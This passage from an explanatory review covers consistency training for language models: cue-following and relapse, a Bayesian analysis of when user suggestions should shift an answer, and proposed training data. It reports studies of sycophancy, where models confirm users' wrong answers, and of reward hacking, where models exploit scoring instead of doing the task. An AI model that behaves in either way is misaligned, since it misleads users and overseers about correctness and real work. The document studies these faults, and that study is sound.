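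If the mechanism behind a cue's influence survives training, the model might also start following the cue again later. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned every model for another 125 steps on harmless, unrelated instructions. Afterwards, all of them followed the cue used in training more often, including the models that had not been trained to ignore it. Once the team subtracted this general increase, no training method showed a clear relapse.

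The comparison covers only two small models, one trained cue type and, in the main runs, one position. The models answered with a letter straight away, although BCT and RMCT were designed for models that reason in writing first. Each method also kept its own settings, which may have affected the ranking. The comparison may also understate RMCT's effect. When Gupta and colleagues ran RMCT in its original setup, it reduced the rate of switching to the cued answer from 65% to about 36%, whereas the rate fell to about 14% in the original experiments.

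### When the clean answer is already bad

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested consistency training on models that already had the fault it is supposed to remove. They fine-tuned open models to show specific bad behaviours and then applied seven forms of consistency training, including ACT and BCT.

The models were first made sycophantic by training them on problems about the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In these examples, the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. The resulting models also confirmed wrong answers. ACT then raised the rate of sycophantic replies by 18.8 percentage points on average, and only 2 of 20 runs improved. BCT raised it by 10.0 points, but the results varied so much between runs that this could be chance.

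Africa and Mani explain that these models' clean answers were often already sycophantic, so training spread the behaviour to more prompts. Since a clean prompt contains no user's guess to agree with, the models may have copied the style of the sycophantic replies, which followed a fixed pattern of praise and validation, more than their content.

The same methods greatly reduced *reward hacking*, where a model exploits the way its work is scored instead of doing the task. ACT lowered its rate by 55.2 points and BCT by 48.5. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses behaviour that varies with the prompt and strengthens behaviour that is stable. The effect on sycophancy also depended on the starting model. Across their experiments with Llama 3.1, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base model but hardly changed it (−0.2) in the version already trained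 as an assistant. Most developers would start from a model already trained as an assistant, though some fine-tune base models directly.

### When a cue is evidence

These results bear on a broader proposal by Pres and colleagues, who argue that developers should train language models for self-consistency in general. Developers now mostly fix sycophancy, factual contradictions and similar faults one at a time, with special datasets or better prompts. Pres and colleagues think this is unlikely to succeed as long as developers score each answer separately during training. Training for consistency also doesn't require gold answers, which matters as developers run short of new public text to train on.

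Their proposal already guards against some of the failures above. It combines the consistency objective with an ordinary training objective, so that a model can't succeed by giving one constant answer. They also acknowledge Africa and Mani's result. For sycophancy, they propose that two prompts that mean the same but reveal different user preferences should get equivalent answers. This rule is sound when the user's opinion is irrelevant to the answer, but sometimes the opinion is relevant.

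Bayes' rule gives a way to tell. Let p₀(a) be the probability that the model gives to option a on its own, and suppose the user is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the other K − 1 options at random. After the user suggests option h, the probability of a should be proportional to

p₀(a) × r if a = h, and p₀(a) × (1 − r)/(K − 1) otherwise.

With four options and r = 0.25, both factors are 0.25, so the suggestion changes nothing. A suggestion is irrelevant only if its source does no better or worse than chance. A user who is right 70% of the time might suggest B when the model alone gives C 60%, B 20% and the other two options 10% each. B should then rise to 64% and C should fall to 27%, so the model should switch to B. If it had given C 95% and B 2%, it should stay with C. The right response depends on how reliable the user is and how sure the model is, and a rule that requires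 the same answer with or without the suggestion takes neither into account.

Ignoring users can still be a reasonable policy. Let k be the share of questions that the model answers correctly without help, and suppose training lowers the influence of right and wrong cues by the same amount d. It gains accuracy where the model is right and the user wrong, and loses it where the user is right and the model wrong. If the two make mistakes independently, accuracy changes by

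d × [k(1 − r) − (1 − k)r] = d(k − r).

Training of this kind therefore helps when the model is right more often than the user. A model that scores 90% on exam questions should mostly ignore a student's guess, but it should rely on a patient to say which tablets she takes, or on a programmer to say which version of a library is installed. The break-even point is low for the small models that Gupta and colleagues tested. ACT reduced the influence of correct cues somewhat more than that of wrong ones. Given its measured effects, training lowers accuracy if the user is right more than about 40% of the time for Gemma, or about 48% for Llama.

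Pres and colleagues' framework could express the better rule, since it also covers cases where the output should change with the input. But someone would then have to specify how reliable the user is or provide the gold answers, and much of the method's appeal is that it trains without labels.

### Data that could teach the difference

Gupta and colleagues tried two kinds of target that depend on whether the cue is correct. *Bayes-BCT* draws each target from the formula above, with r set to 0.5 or 0.8. *Gold-gated BCT* uses the gold answers to keep the model's clean answer if it is right, replace a wrong one if the cue is right, and drop the remaining questions. The table shows how much the influence of each kind of cue on Gemma fell, in percentage points, averaged over all four positions.

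| Targets | Wrong cues | Correct cues |
|---|---|---|
| Clean answers (BCT) | 30.4 | 38.4 |
| Bayes-BCT, r = 0.5 | 23.4 | 30.8 |
| Bayes-BCT, r = 0.8 | 19.1 | 27.6 |
| Gold-gated BCT | 22.9 | 24.3 |

Gupta and colleagues call a fix selective if it reduces the influence of wrong cues by at least 5 points and that of correct cues by at most half as much. None of these fixes comes close to meeting that definition. The new targets mostly weakened the influence of wrong and correct cues alike, and on Llama neither kind of target clearly reduced the influence of wrong cues.

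The data may partly explain this. Bayes-BCT with r = 0.8 trains the model to rely on a source that was right only 20% of the time. Based on the reported counts, gold-gating leaves about 690 of Gemma's 1,213 questions, and less training on cues could by itself weaken the effect. A harder problem is that right and wrong cues had the same wording, so the model could tell them apart only by checking the suggestion against its own knowledge of the question. A small model that must reply with a single letter has little chance to do that.

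Other training methods look more promising, judging by Gupta and colleagues' summary. Qian Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning with cues that were right half the time and rewarded correct answers whether or not the cue was right. Their models still benefited from correct cues. On four-option questions, a source that is right half the time is worth some trust. Elias Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that training a model only to resist persuasion makes it worse at accepting good advice, while preference training, which shows the model a better and a worse reply, can teach it when to accept advice. Larger models can also become worse at accepting correct input. Haoran Tang and Rajiv Khanna trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on targets equivalent to BCT's, and both became less likely to agree with users who were right.

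A dataset meant to teach the difference would probably need to show how far to trust the cue. One version of a question could say that the suggestion comes from a colleague who is right nine times out of ten, and another that it comes from someone guessing, with the suggestions correct at those rates. Other versions could give a reason that the model can check, such as "I think it's 180 km, because 60 times 3 is 180", or one that contains a mistake. Bakshi and colleagues' results suggest that reasons help, since their financial advisers handled changed answers far better once the client had explained the change. The cues should also appear at every position. The test should pair each wrong cue with a correct one on the same question, for the same reason that paraphrase tests need variants whose answers change.
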